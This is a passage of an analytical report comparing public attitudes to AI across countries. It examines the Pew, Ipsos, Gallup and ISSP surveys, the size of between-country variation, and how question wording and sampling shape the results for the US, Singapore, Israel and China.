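The third view of the evidence emphasizes that many people in every country disagree with their national average, so grouping countries as "wealthy and English-speaking" describes only the averages. In their October 2026 report on the ISSP, Bautista and colleagues calculated that about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI is between countries and the rest is between people in the same country.

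National averages can be far apart even when differences between countries make up such a small share of the variation in opinion. Those numbers are therefore easy to misread as showing that it is almost pointless to ask whether Americans or Westerners are more worried than others.

### Jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery

On average across the 29 countries, about 60% of adults worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to about 82% in the Philippines, and was about 68% in the United States. Lithuania was also near the low end and Greece near the high end. Many other countries were too close together to rank.

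Americans were therefore more worried about jobs than people in most other countries. Pew's newer question on jobs produced a similar result. TechSpot reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, making them the third most pessimistic public among the 37 countries.

How Americans compare with people in other countries depends on the use of AI. On average across the countries, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and Americans were again more uncomfortable than average. About half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them, and Americans were close to that average. The surgery result weakens the claim that Americans dislike AI in general more than other people do. It doesn't overturn the claim, because Americans weren't clearly more relaxed than average on any of the three questions.

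The questions also cover more than most people now mean by AI. ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) defines AI as "the ability of a robot or computer to perform tasks commonly associated with humans", and the jobs question also mentions machines and computer programmes, so someone worried about warehouse robots would count as worried. None of the three questions is about chatbots. Another question covers how people feel about having to communicate with an AI instead of a person, but countries could leave it out.

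Other research supports the idea that attitudes depend on how AI is used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. People tended to be more supportive where they saw AI as adding to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, than where they saw it as replacing human judgment or threatening civil liberties, as in surveillance. Only about 10% of the publications compared countries, though, and 28% covered the United States, so the review is better evidence on how opinion varies by use than by country.

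*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from systems that only advise humans to weapons that kill without human control. Support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force in all nine countries, including China and the United States, and the paper calls the differences between countries "moderate". People in two countries can agree on which use is worst and still differ in how much they support the six uses overall. Military AI is also a special case, because hawkish people were more supportive of it.

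### What "5 to 7 percent" means

The figure from Bautista and colleagues is an intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in answers that lies between countries. For a yes-or-no answer, such as worried or not worried, the usual calculation assumes that each person has some underlying level of worry and answers "worried" once it passes a threshold. It measures differences between countries in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who are worried divided by the share who aren't. An average of 60% becomes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If σ² is the variance between countries on this scale, then

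intraclass correlation = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

The term π²/3, about 3.29, represents the variation between people in the same country. It is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that people's worry is assumed to follow around their country's average. It is the same for every yes-or-no question, and researchers estimate only σ² from the survey data.

If the intraclass correlation is 6%, the middle of the reported range, then σ² is 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94, or about 0.21, and the standard deviation is about 0.46. If the countries follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or between about −0.5 and 1.3 in log-odds. In percentages, that range is roughly 38% to 79%.

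An intraclass correlation of 6% is therefore compatible with fewer than four in ten people being worried in one country and nearly eight in ten in another. The ISSP results on jobs fit this range well, with Finland inside it and the Philippines just outside. The United States is about three quarters of a standard deviation above the average, which is high but not extreme.

The same calculation for other values shows how large the differences between countries would have to be to produce a big percentage:

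| Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation in log-odds | Where most countries fall, around an average of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 51% to 68% |
| 6% | 0.46 | 38% to 79% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 20% to 90% |
| 50% | 1.81 | 4% to 98% |

A simpler example shows why the percentages are so low. If two countries are the same size, and 50% of people are worried in one and 70% in the other, pollsters would call that a large gap. With each worried person counted as 1 and everyone else as 0, the variance of all the answers is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Each country's average is only 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.6, so the variance between the countries is 0.1², or 0.01, which is about 4% of the total. Individual answers can only be 0 or 1, so they are much more spread out than the averages.

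### Which claims it rebuts

A low intraclass correlation is good evidence against guessing what a person thinks from their nationality, and it also counts against the idea that a whole nation shares one attitude to AI. Based on the ISSP percentages on jobs, two randomly chosen Finns would give the same answer, worried or not, about 51% of the time, and a Finn and an American would do so about 47% of the time. It is an ecological fallacy to assume that a particular American is worried about AI because Americans are worried on average. The term refers to inferring how individuals behave from a pattern among country averages.

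This view does not contradict claims about national averages. A minority of people in Finland worry about their jobs being automated, compared with about two thirds of adults in the United States, and that difference could matter a great deal to a politician. Pew Research Center (2025) also compared averages when it found that, out of 25 countries, the United States and Italy tied for the largest share of people mainly concerned about AI. An intraclass correlation of 6% is not evidence against that finding.

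People do differ more within countries than between them, but this finding is weaker than it sounds, because it would be true of almost any question on which people disagree. As the last row of the table shows, differences between countries would equal those within them only if almost everyone in some countries was worried and almost no one in others was.

The 93% includes every difference between people in the same country, along with careless answers and passing moods, not just divisions between old and young or left and right. In Pew's 2025 study, the gap in concern between older and younger Greeks was 41 points, larger than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries, but the age gap among Americans was only 7 points. Flanders and Nungsari found that most of the variation lay within groups of people, even when those groups were defined by similar values.

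### Interview dates and missing countries

The ISSP interviews reportedly took place between late 2022 and early 2026, but the questionnaire was not final until 25 August 2023. Either some country used an earlier draft or the reported start date is wrong. Even if the start date is wrong, the interviews were spread over a long period. The Swiss survey ran from February to July 2024, according to the data archive SWISSUbase, and the Australian one began in November 2024, according to the research consortium ACSPRI.

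Interview dates matter because concern jumped between 2022 and 2023. A country with very early interviews could look less concerned than its neighbours merely because of the date, so some of the 5 to 7% may reflect when people answered instead of where they live. Different interview methods could have a similar effect. The Swiss, for example, received invitations by post to answer online, and paper forms if they hadn't replied, whereas other countries could use interviewers.

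Adding China and Singapore, which the ISSP lacks, would probably change the intraclass correlation very little. If only about 38% of people in each were worried about jobs, two standard deviations below the average and lower than in Finland, the correlation would rise from 6% to about 7%. Two very unusual countries out of 31 hardly affect the result, so the correlation can be low even if a few countries differ greatly from the rest.

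### Older studies with Singapore included

An earlier survey by Pew did include Singapore. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed Pew's telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, a term Pew uses because the list includes Taiwan. The interviews took place from December 2019 to March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The results are therefore dated, but they are a useful check on the arithmetic above.

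The intraclass correlation was 6.6%, close to the ISSP's figure, which means that only about a fifteenth of the variation was between countries. Yet the share of people who called AI a good thing for society ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India. Singapore was second at 83%, and the United States was twelfth at 56%. This gap between Singaporeans and Americans existed before most people had ever used a chatbot. The percentages leave out the 14% who gave no clear answer, such as people who said "both" or "don't know".

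Americans were not unusual at the time. Rice and Wu grouped the economies by average opinion, adjusted for differences in their populations, and found two clusters. The less favorable one included the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, but also Brazil, Russia and Malaysia. The more favorable one included Italy, Sweden, India and several East Asian economies. By 2025, half of Italians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI. The two surveys asked questions too different to show how far Italian opinion has moved, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a country's place in a ranking is permanent.

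Rice and Wu also found that nationality predicted a person's opinion better than any other single factor they compared, including sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and views about science. Together, the personal characteristics explained nearly twice as much of the variation as nationality did, but all the predictors combined explained only 14% of it. Most of the disagreement about AI within countries came from things the survey hadn't measured. Age made almost no difference, whereas Pew found wide age gaps in many countries in 2025.

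Flanders and Nungsari cite another study of twenty countries, Wang (2025), which concluded that both individual and national characteristics affect how people see AI. That fits Rice and Wu's results but doesn't settle how much each matters. Wang's data may have been collected years before publication, as Rice and Wu's five-year-old interviews were, so it is safer to treat the study as evidence about past opinion than about opinion in 2026.

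## Why surveys of the same countries disagree: question wording and samples

In early 2025, Pew and Ipsos both asked Indonesians about AI and got very different answers. On Pew's three-way question, 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, slightly below the median for the 25 countries surveyed. In the Ipsos survey of 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI, people in Indonesia and China were the most excited. By contrast, YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports that Indonesians were the most likely to feel "cautious" about AI's growing role in daily life, at 34%.

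All three results could be accurate, because the pollsters asked different questions and surveyed different groups of Indonesians. The case that people in Asia and Latin America are enthusiastic about AI relies heavily on Ipsos surveys, and much of it has the same problem.

### Four ways to ask

The main surveys use four kinds of question, which differ most in how they handle mixed feelings. The table shows how three imaginary people would probably answer each kind.

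| Person | Three-way question (Pew) | Agree-disagree question (Ipsos) | Yes or no for each emotion (Gallup) | Good or bad for humanity (World Values Survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hopeful, a little worried | More excited | Excited and nervous | Positive and negative | Probably good |
| Very hopeful and very worried | Equally both | Excited and nervous | Positive and negative | Could go either way |
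| Hardly any feeling about it | Equally both | Neither | Neither | Could go either way |

Pew's middle answer groups people who are torn about AI with people who don't much care. The Ipsos and Gallup formats separate the two, but they can't show which of a person's feelings is stronger.

In Pew's 2025 survey, 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, 38% were equally concerned and excited, and 50% were more concerned. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI makes them excited, and 38% of Americans did (the match with Pew's mixed group is a coincidence). If everyone in Pew's more excited group agreed with the Ipsos statement and nobody in the more concerned group did, the Ipsos question would show 48% excited if all of the mixed group agreed, and 38% if about three quarters did (10 + 0.74 × 38 ≈ 38). The same people could therefore be reported as 10% excited or 38% excited,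 depending on the question.

This is only an illustration, because someone who is more concerned than excited may still be somewhat excited. The two surveys also ask about different things. Ipsos asks about "products and services using AI", while Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life. Someone can enjoy a translation app and still dislike the idea of AI spreading everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to worry. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that in 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited. A separate question about worry should therefore find between 52% and 89% of Americans worried, depending on how the mixed group answers. Gallup found 74%. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, an average of 65% in North America were nervous about AI products and services. Both figures fall within that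 range, so the three surveys are compatible even though their headline numbers differ.

Two of the American polls that Roser collected show a different effect when the middle answer is removed. Quinnipiac's question has no middle answer, and its positive share is 25 points higher than in Pew's 2026 figures, while its negative share is only 3 points higher. This is the pattern we would see if most people with mixed feelings chose the positive answer when they had to pick a side. The two polls asked about different things, so that may not be what happened, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that people in Pew's middle group are secretly worried.

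The World Values Survey asks about humanity as a whole, and people are often more pessimistic about society than about themselves. Gallup's respondents expected more from AI for their own daily lives than for their countries. Stanford HAI describes a similar gap in the 2025 Ipsos data, where North Americans and Europeans were more hopeful about AI improving their own jobs than about the job market. A country could therefore look more pessimistic in the World Values Survey than in the Ipsos survey even if respondents to both held the same views.

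### What Gallup learned by testing its questions

Gallup found many of these problems in its 48 trial interviews before the 2026 survey began. In these cognitive interviews, the interviewer asked people how they understood a question and how they reached their answer.

Lau and Nugroho report that the draft question that made people choose between "hopeful" and "worried" drew more thoughtful responses than the other general questions, but many didn't fit either option. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT and called it his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI might kill people. A British participant was "not so worried" for themselves but was worried about people early in their careers. Others felt one way about AI today and another about where it was heading.

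The separate yes/no items that replaced this question let the South African report all his feelings, but combining them creates a new problem. Gallup counts a person as having a positive feeling if they say "yes" to at least one positive emotion, so a longer list of positive emotions would produce a higher positive share. The balance between positive and negative feelings therefore depends partly on which emotions Gallup lists, such as curiosity, which it counts as positive.

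Interviews with 48 people in four countries can reveal that a question confuses or annoys people, but the sample is far too small to measure how much the question shifts the results. The interviews therefore don't show that Gallup's format is better than Pew's for comparing countries. To measure the effect of the format, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample in several countries. Without such an experiment, calculations like the American one above can only show that two results are compatible.

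### People who agree with everything

Agree-disagree questions are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. If this tendency is stronger in Indonesia than in Germany, Indonesians will appear more excited about AI even if people in both countries feel the same.

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, which allows a rough check for a tendency to agree with any statement, since people who agree with everything will agree with both. Ipsos (2026) reports regional averages of 64% excited and 52% nervous in Asia-Pacific. These add up to 116%, so at least 16% agreed with both. The total is 103% in Latin America, 94% in North America and 89% in Europe. This pattern would fit a greater tendency to agree among people in Asia and Latin America, but they may simply have more mixed feelings.

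A simple model shows how much acquiescence could matter. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and everyone else answers sincerely. If a share *e* of the sincere people are excited and a share *n* are nervous, the survey will find

excited = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *e*

nervous = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *n*

and subtracting one from the other gives

excited − nervous = (1 − *a*) × (*e* − *n*)

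In this model, acquiescence raises the shares of people who say they are excited and nervous and narrows the gap between them, but it can't change which is larger. In Asia-Pacific and Latin America, more people say they are excited than say they are nervous, so the same must be true of the sincere respondents there.

The next table shows an extreme version of the model, which assumes that nobody in Europe agrees automatically and that acquiescence is the only reason the totals are higher elsewhere.

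| Region | Excited, reported | Nervous, reported | Automatic agreement needed | Excited, adjusted | Nervous, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | 24% | 52% | 37% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | 13% | 50% | 39% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% | 5% | 26% | 63% |

Acquiescence would then account for about half of the 25-point gap in excitement between Asia-Pacific and Europe, and about a third of the gap between Latin America and Europe. The order of the regions stays the same. The adjustment is probably too large, because some people who agreed with both statements really felt both ways. But it could be too small if sincere mixed feelings are rarer in Asia than in Europe.

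Extreme response style is the tendency to choose the ends of a scale. Pew's 2025 survey gives some idea of where it is common. Poushter and colleagues asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI, with answers from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all". On average across the four questions, 46% of Indians, 45% of Israelis and 43% of Nigerians chose one of those two extremes, compared with about 30% of Americans, 20% of South Koreans and 18% of Japanese. The three Latin American countries did not stand out, at between 27% and 34%.

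Some of these differences must reflect real opinions, since 71% of Indians had a lot of trust in their own country. But the low Japanese and South Korean figures fit their answers on AI in general, where more than half chose Pew's middle option. A habit of choosing middle options could also affect the ISSP results, which count only ratings from 0 to 3 out of 10 as uncomfortable. In a country where people avoid the ends of the scale, fewer will count as uncomfortable with driverless cars, regardless of how they feel about them.

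On the same trust questions, 79% of people in Nigeria trusted the United States to regulate AI and 79% trusted China. Indonesians and Kenyans were also fairly trusting of everyone, but Brazilians, Argentines and Mexicans were not. This is some evidence that Latin Americans don't say yes to everything, though a trust scale isn't the same as an agree-disagree question.

### Who joins an online panel

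Ipsos mostly recruits from opt-in online panels. In a country where nearly everyone is online, quotas for age, sex and region can produce a reasonable cross-section of the population. But in India or Indonesia, the panels leave out most villagers, older people and poor people. Ipsos cautions that its samples in such countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and that the results reflect the views of the population's more "connected" members.

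Pew's surveys suggest that connected people feel differently about AI from everyone else. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. People with less education are generally more concerned than excited. Both differences would make enthusiasm for AI look higher in an online panel than it is in the whole population.

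The size of the error depends on how many people the panel misses and how different they are:

error = share missing × (panel's figure − missing people's figure)

A panel might miss 40% of a country's adults. If 65% of the adults it reaches are excited about AI, compared with 40% of those it misses, the true national figure is 55% and the panel overstates it by 10 points. In a country where the panel misses only 5% of adults, the same difference in opinion would cause an error of about 1 point. Panels that miss more people in poorer countries than in richer ones can therefore exaggerate the gap in opinion between them, even if the pollster uses identical methods in both.

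A sample with too many young people distorts results more in some countries than in others. In Pew's 2025 survey, older Brazilians were far more concerned about AI than younger ones, while the age gap among Americans was small. Such a sample would make concern in Brazil look much lower but hardly change the American result. Weighting by age can correct this only if the older Brazilians in an online panel resemble those outside it, and a 65-year-old who fills in internet surveys is probably not typical.

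Data on AI use give the clearest sign that online samples differ from the wider population. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 66% of people in the Melbourne–KPMG survey regularly used AI on purpose. All 48,340 respondents answered online. Gallup's 2026 survey, which drew random samples and also reached people who are offline, gave a very different picture a year later. According to ABC Color, an average of 57% had never used AI at all. The two surveys cover different countries, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole contrast. (Gault reports that 43% used AI daily in the Gallup survey. Since 43% and 57% add up to 100%, the 43% is almost certainly the share who had ever used it.)

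Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne–KPMG survey can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies, and singles out Nigeria. It adds that the researchers found the differences between countries held after controlling for age and education, which roughly means comparing a young Nigerian graduate with a young German graduate instead of comparing all the Nigerians in the sample with all the Germans.

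The difference remained after controlling for age and education, so the large number of young graduates in the Nigerian sample can't be the only reason Nigerians looked keen on AI. But these controls can't make up for people missing from the sample. Young Nigerian graduates who join survey panels may be keener on technology than those who don't, and adjusting for age and education wouldn't reveal that. The results also aren't controlled for living in a city, which Stanford HAI lists as one of the ways the sample is skewed. They are therefore reasonable evidence that connected Nigerians are more positive about AI than connected Germans, but much weaker evidence about the two countries as a whole.

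Panels can also make trends hard to interpret. In the Ipsos data, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country, while the share who were excited rose by 2. Indian opinion may have shifted that fast, but a change in who joined the panel could have the same effect. Readers can't tell from the published percentages which explanation is right.

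### Interviewers and screens

Random samples don't make answers fully comparable across countries, because Pew does not interview everyone in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) shows that 4,842 of the 5,023 Americans in the June 2025 survey answered online and only 181 by telephone. Pew also used an online panel in Australia, but interviewers asked the questions in every other country.

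A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how the interview takes place. People are often more polite or agreeable to an interviewer than to a screen, so Americans and Australians, who answered on a screen, may have felt freer to be negative. Both countries were among the three most concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, which is consistent with such an effect. It is also unclear how candid people in China are with any pollster.

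The interview method can't be the main reason why countries differ, though. Among the 13 countries where Pew interviewed people by telephone, the share mainly concerned about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy. Among the ten with face-to-face interviews, it ranged from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil. The range within each group is about as wide as the range across the whole survey.

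A small mode effect could still change the ranking. If answering online added 5 percentage points to concern in the United States and Australia, the US figure without that effect would be 45%, level with Canada and behind Italy, Brazil and Greece. Americans would still be far more concerned than South Koreans or Israelis. It is therefore much more certain that Americans are worried than that they are the most worried.

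The American polls don't show how much more positive people's answers are when they speak to an interviewer. Quinnipiac's was the only one of Roser's five surveys conducted entirely by telephone, and it had the largest share of positive answers. Speaking to an interviewer may have raised that share, but so may the lack of a middle answer in Quinnipiac's question, and the two explanations can't be separated.

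The survey method also seems to affect how many people decline to answer. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, the median share who gave no answer was about 2% in countries surveyed by telephone and about 10% in countries surveyed face to face. The interviewer's presence is probably not the main cause of this difference, because most of the countries surveyed face to face are poorer and fewer people there know about AI.

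### People who have never heard of AI

Pollsters also differ in how they handle people who don't know what AI is. Gallup doesn't ask them the attitude questions, while Pew gives everyone a definition and then asks. In Gallup's survey, according to Gault, a median of 81% had heard of AI tools.

In Pew's 2025 survey, 49% of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians, 35% of Indians and 30% of Brazilians had heard or read nothing about AI, compared with 5% of Americans. Yet only 5% of Indonesians gave no answer when Pew asked how they felt about AI, so at least 38% gave an opinion despite having heard or read nothing about it. "Equally concerned and excited" is a natural choice for someone in that position, and 49% of Indonesians chose it.

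Gallup would have skipped those people, so its results describe a better informed and probably more connected group. This may help explain why Kenya had one of the highest shares of positive feelings in Gallup's survey, while Pew found more Kenyans mainly concerned than mainly excited. The way Gallup handled mixed feelings and curiosity would also make its results more positive than Pew's.

Gallup's approach is better for finding out what people think of AI, and Pew's is better for describing how a whole population would react to the idea. A filter is less of a problem than an online panel, because the pollster knows how many people were removed and can report the number. Excluding people who have never used AI would go further than Gallup does and would lose real opinions. Lau and Nugroho found that many nonusers had reasoned views. One Indian nonuser, for example, explained that AI tools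 improve with more training data.

### Differences that appear in both kinds of survey

Differences between countries are most convincing when they appear in both random samples and online panels, even though the questions differ. The table compares Pew's 2025 results with the 2026 Ipsos averages. The Pew figures are medians across the countries Pew surveyed in each region, and Ipsos surveyed a different set of countries.

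| Region (countries in Pew's survey) | Pew: mainly excited | Pew: mainly excited or equally both | Pew: mainly concerned | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America (2) | 10% | 51% | 48% | 29% | 65% |
| Europe (10) | 16% | 62% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Latin America (3) | 13% | 54% | 39% | 56% | 47% |
| Asia-Pacific (5) | 16% | 63% | 28% | 64% | 52% |

North Americans are the least excited and the most worried in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys. The gap with Europeans is 12 points for concern in Pew's survey and 15 points for nervousness in Ipsos's. Internet access is high on both sides of the Atlantic, so panel bias is unlikely to explain the gap, and the adjustment for acquiescence barely changed it. Gallup's results from random samples in the United States and Canada are consistent with this.

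People in Asia-Pacific are less worried than North Americans in both surveys, and Pew's figure for the region would be even lower without Australia. But the evidence that Asians are much more excited about AI than Europeans comes from panel surveys. The gap is 25 points in the Ipsos survey and close to zero in Pew's, even if everyone with mixed feelings counts as excited. Wording alone can't explain that difference, so the other causes are probably respondents' tendency to agree with statements, panel bias and the choice of countries. Ipsos includes Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, where people may really be more excited than in Japan or India.

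Latin American enthusiasm for AI is the least consistent finding across the surveys. Latin Americans are much more excited than Europeans in the Ipsos survey but slightly less excited in Pew's, where Brazil, Argentina and Mexico all had above-median concern. This difference would fit an Ipsos panel that reaches mainly younger and better connected people, particularly in Brazil, where opinion differs so widely by age. It may also explain why Brazilians appear as worried as Americans in one survey and hopeful in another. To test this, Ipsos or Pew could put both questions to a random sample of Brazilians and compare the answers of those who are and aren't regularly online.

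The link between wealth and pessimism is also weaker in random samples. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* calls richer countries "consistently more pessimistic" about AI, citing Ipsos polling. But in Pew's 2025 survey, median concern was only 5 points higher in wealthy countries than in the others. The larger gap in the Ipsos data probably comes partly from its panels, which miss the most people in the poorest countries.

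## Singapore, Israel and China compared with the United States

People in Singapore, Israel and China have given more favorable answers about AI than Americans on nearly every question in surveys that covered both their country and the United States. The quality of the evidence varies by country. Pew interviewed random samples of Israelis in two consecutive years and found the same level of enthusiasm each time. The gaps between China and the United States are larger, but most of the Chinese figures come from online panels, and some respondents may be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes. Singaporeans are less negative than Americans, but whether they count as enthusiastic depends on the question.

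Two more surveys compare Singaporeans with Americans. GlobeScan, a research company, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 (*Global Divide in AI Sentiment*). Respondents rated the seriousness of global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and GlobeScan published the answers of Generation Z (people born from about 1997 onward). Ngo (2025), in *Workers in Singapore more optimistic about AI than peers in US, UK*, reports on a LinkedIn survey of how optimistic professionals were that AI would improve their work lives.

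The table shows the main figures that allow a direct comparison. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Survey | Answer | United States | Singapore | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 | More excited than concerned | 10% | – | 29% | – |
| Pew 2025 | More concerned than excited | 50% | – | 21% | – |
| Pew 2026 | More excited than concerned | 9% | – | 29% | – |
| Pew 2026 | More concerned than excited | 52% | 50% at most | Under 29% | – |
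| Ipsos 2025 | AI products and services make me excited | 38% | – | – | 84% |
| Gallup 2026 | AI will mostly help my country | 36% | 69% or 77% | – | 93% |
| GlobeScan 2025 | The dangers of AI are "very serious" (Generation Z) | 40% | 30% | – | 13% |
| LinkedIn 2025 | Optimistic about AI at work (professionals) | 54% | 69% | – | – |
| Pew 2019–20 | AI is a good thing for society | 56% | 83% | – | – |

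### Singapore

The best evidence that Singaporeans see AI more favorably than Americans comes from random samples. In Gallup's survey, Singaporeans were about twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to help their country. In the interviews Rice and Wu analyzed, which took place before ChatGPT's release, the gap was already 27 points, far more than sampling error could produce.

Singaporeans were also positive about AI in the Ipsos surveys. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more of them were excited than nervous about AI products and services, and that over 80% expected these to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. On a similar question in the 2026 edition, Ipsos found an average of 66% across 32 countries. Comparing excitement with nervousness is more informative than asking about change, because people who expect AI to take their jobs would also agree that it will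 change their lives. Stanford HAI nevertheless treats the expectation of change as a sign of optimism.

Economics Observatory calls Singapore an exception in the Ipsos data because it is wealthy and strongly optimistic about AI, while other rich countries are the most cautious. Singapore would look less exceptional in Pew's surveys, where South Korea and Israel are also wealthy and not very worried. Israel is missing from the 2025 Ipsos data, which makes Singapore's combination of wealth and optimism seem rarer than it is.

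Pew's 2026 study is the main reason to doubt that Singaporeans are keen on AI. According to АПН, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in five countries. Singapore is not one of them, so at least as many Singaporeans must have been mainly concerned as mainly excited. It isn't among the four most concerned countries either, and in the lowest of those, Canada, 50% were mainly concerned. Singaporeans could be much less concerned than Americans, at 52%, or only slightly less.

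The same study found that Singaporeans share some of Americans' worries about jobs and inequality. Nigeria was the only one of the 37 countries where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them. In all 37, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than narrow it.

A survey by Ipsos and Google seems to contradict Pew's result. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Study*, 58% of 1,000 Singaporeans were excited about AI's potential and 42% were concerned about its risks. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose one or the other. Both results could be right if most people with mixed feelings lean toward excitement. For example, in a hypothetical country where 20% were mainly excited, 30% mainly concerned and 50% equally both on Pew's question, the excited share would reach 58% if about three quarters of the mixed group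 chose "excited".

Flanders and Nungsari used the World Values Survey to sort countries into three groups by their values, leaving out opinions on AI. Singapore and the United States fell in the same group of ten. Of the people in that group who gave an opinion, an average of 61% called AI good for humanity, compared with 66% in a group of four countries that includes Egypt and Indonesia, and 57% in the remaining ten. The group average is a poor guide to opinion in either Singapore or the United States, because opinion varied considerably among countries in the same group. But it suggests that a country can have fairly secular and liberal values, as both countries do by the paper's measures, without being hostile to AI.

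Among workers, the difference is moderate. In the LinkedIn survey, Singaporean professionals were 15 percentage points more likely than Americans to be optimistic, but less likely than professionals in India (78%) or the United Arab Emirates (77%). The survey shows little about retired people or manual workers. But it compares people in fairly similar jobs, so the gap is less likely to come from sampling mostly city dwellers in one country and a broader population in the other.

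The 10-point gap in GlobeScan's survey is less certain. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per market, of whom perhaps 200 belonged to Generation Z. With two groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between 40% and 30% is about 9 points, only just smaller than the gap. Young Singaporeans were as likely as young Britons to call the dangers of AI very serious, and more likely than young Germans (24%) or Swedes (18%), so this survey alone would not suggest that Singapore is unusually relaxed about AI.

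Local surveys also show that support and worry coexist. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found widespread support for using and developing AI, and for regulating it. RSIS's *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), based on another online survey of Singapore residents, found concern about harm and ethics. In a survey of 1,014 people for RSIS's *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in SG* (2026), those who engaged more with the ethics of AI were also more familiar with it, so the worried people are not simply those who know little about the technology.

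Singaporeans are therefore nervous as well as excited. They are more hopeful about AI than Americans in surveys of random samples, online panels and professionals alike. They seem keen on AI in the Gallup and Ipsos surveys, but not in Pew's.

### Israel

In Pew's 2025 study, 29% of Israelis were more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries and almost three times the American share. More Israelis (34%) had mixed feelings. Israel stands out at least as much for its low level of concern, which was 29 points below the American level.

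Two differences in how Pew collected the answers could have exaggerated the gap. One is that 16% of Israelis gave no answer, compared with 2% of Americans. But even if all of those Israelis were more concerned than excited, the total in Israel would be 37%, still well below the American 50%.

The other difference is that Israelis answered face to face and Americans mostly online. Face-to-face interviews alone clearly don't produce Israeli levels of enthusiasm, because in nine other countries where Pew used them, the share of people who were mainly excited ranged from 10% in Brazil to 20% in Nigeria.

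The 2026 study is a further check because Pew drew a new sample. АПН reports that 29% of Israelis were again mainly excited and that they outnumbered the mainly concerned. The mainly concerned share was therefore below 29%, more than 20 points lower than in the United States. The same gap appeared in two separate samples, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Enthusiasm in Israel depends heavily on age. Poushter and colleagues found that 46% of Israelis under 35 were mainly excited in 2025, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Even the older group was more enthusiastic than Americans as a whole. Israel's young population explains little of its lead. If 10% of Israeli adults moved from the youngest group to the oldest, the national figure would fall by only about 3 points (0.10 × 31).

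Pew's report describes differences by age, gender, education and internet use but doesn't compare Jewish and Arab Israelis. Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population, and their views may differ, especially since Gallup found more negative than positive feelings about AI in the Palestinian territories. But Gallup's results there don't measure the views of Arab citizens of Israel, who live in a different economy and under a different government.

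Some arithmetic shows how much a split could matter. If *J* is the share of Jewish and other non-Arab Israelis who are mainly excited and *A* is the share of Arab citizens, then

0.8 × *J* + 0.2 × *A* = 29%

*J* would be 36% if no Arab citizens were mainly excited and 21% if 60% of them were. In both cases the Israeli majority would be at least twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited. The national average could still describe Arab citizens poorly, and the arithmetic can't show whether they are closer to Americans or to other Israelis.

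Israel stands out less in the ISSP results on specific uses of AI. Bautista and colleagues name several countries with unusually high or low figures on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and Israel is not among them. People who are excited about AI in daily life may still not want robotic surgery. Israelis were probably closer to the average on these questions than on Pew's general question, although some of the ISSP interviews are older.

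The comparison between Israel and the United States is the best supported of the three, at least on excitement and concern. Pew asked random samples in both countries the same question and found nearly the same gap in both years. Israelis are much less worried than Americans and more often excited, though those who said they were mainly excited were not a majority in either year.

### Where the Chinese figure comes from

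In China, 84% of people are excited about AI products and services, compared with 38% of Americans, according to Ipsos's 2025 data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to a footnote in the report, Ipsos provided the Chinese data for that year, but the data "may not appear in their published reports".

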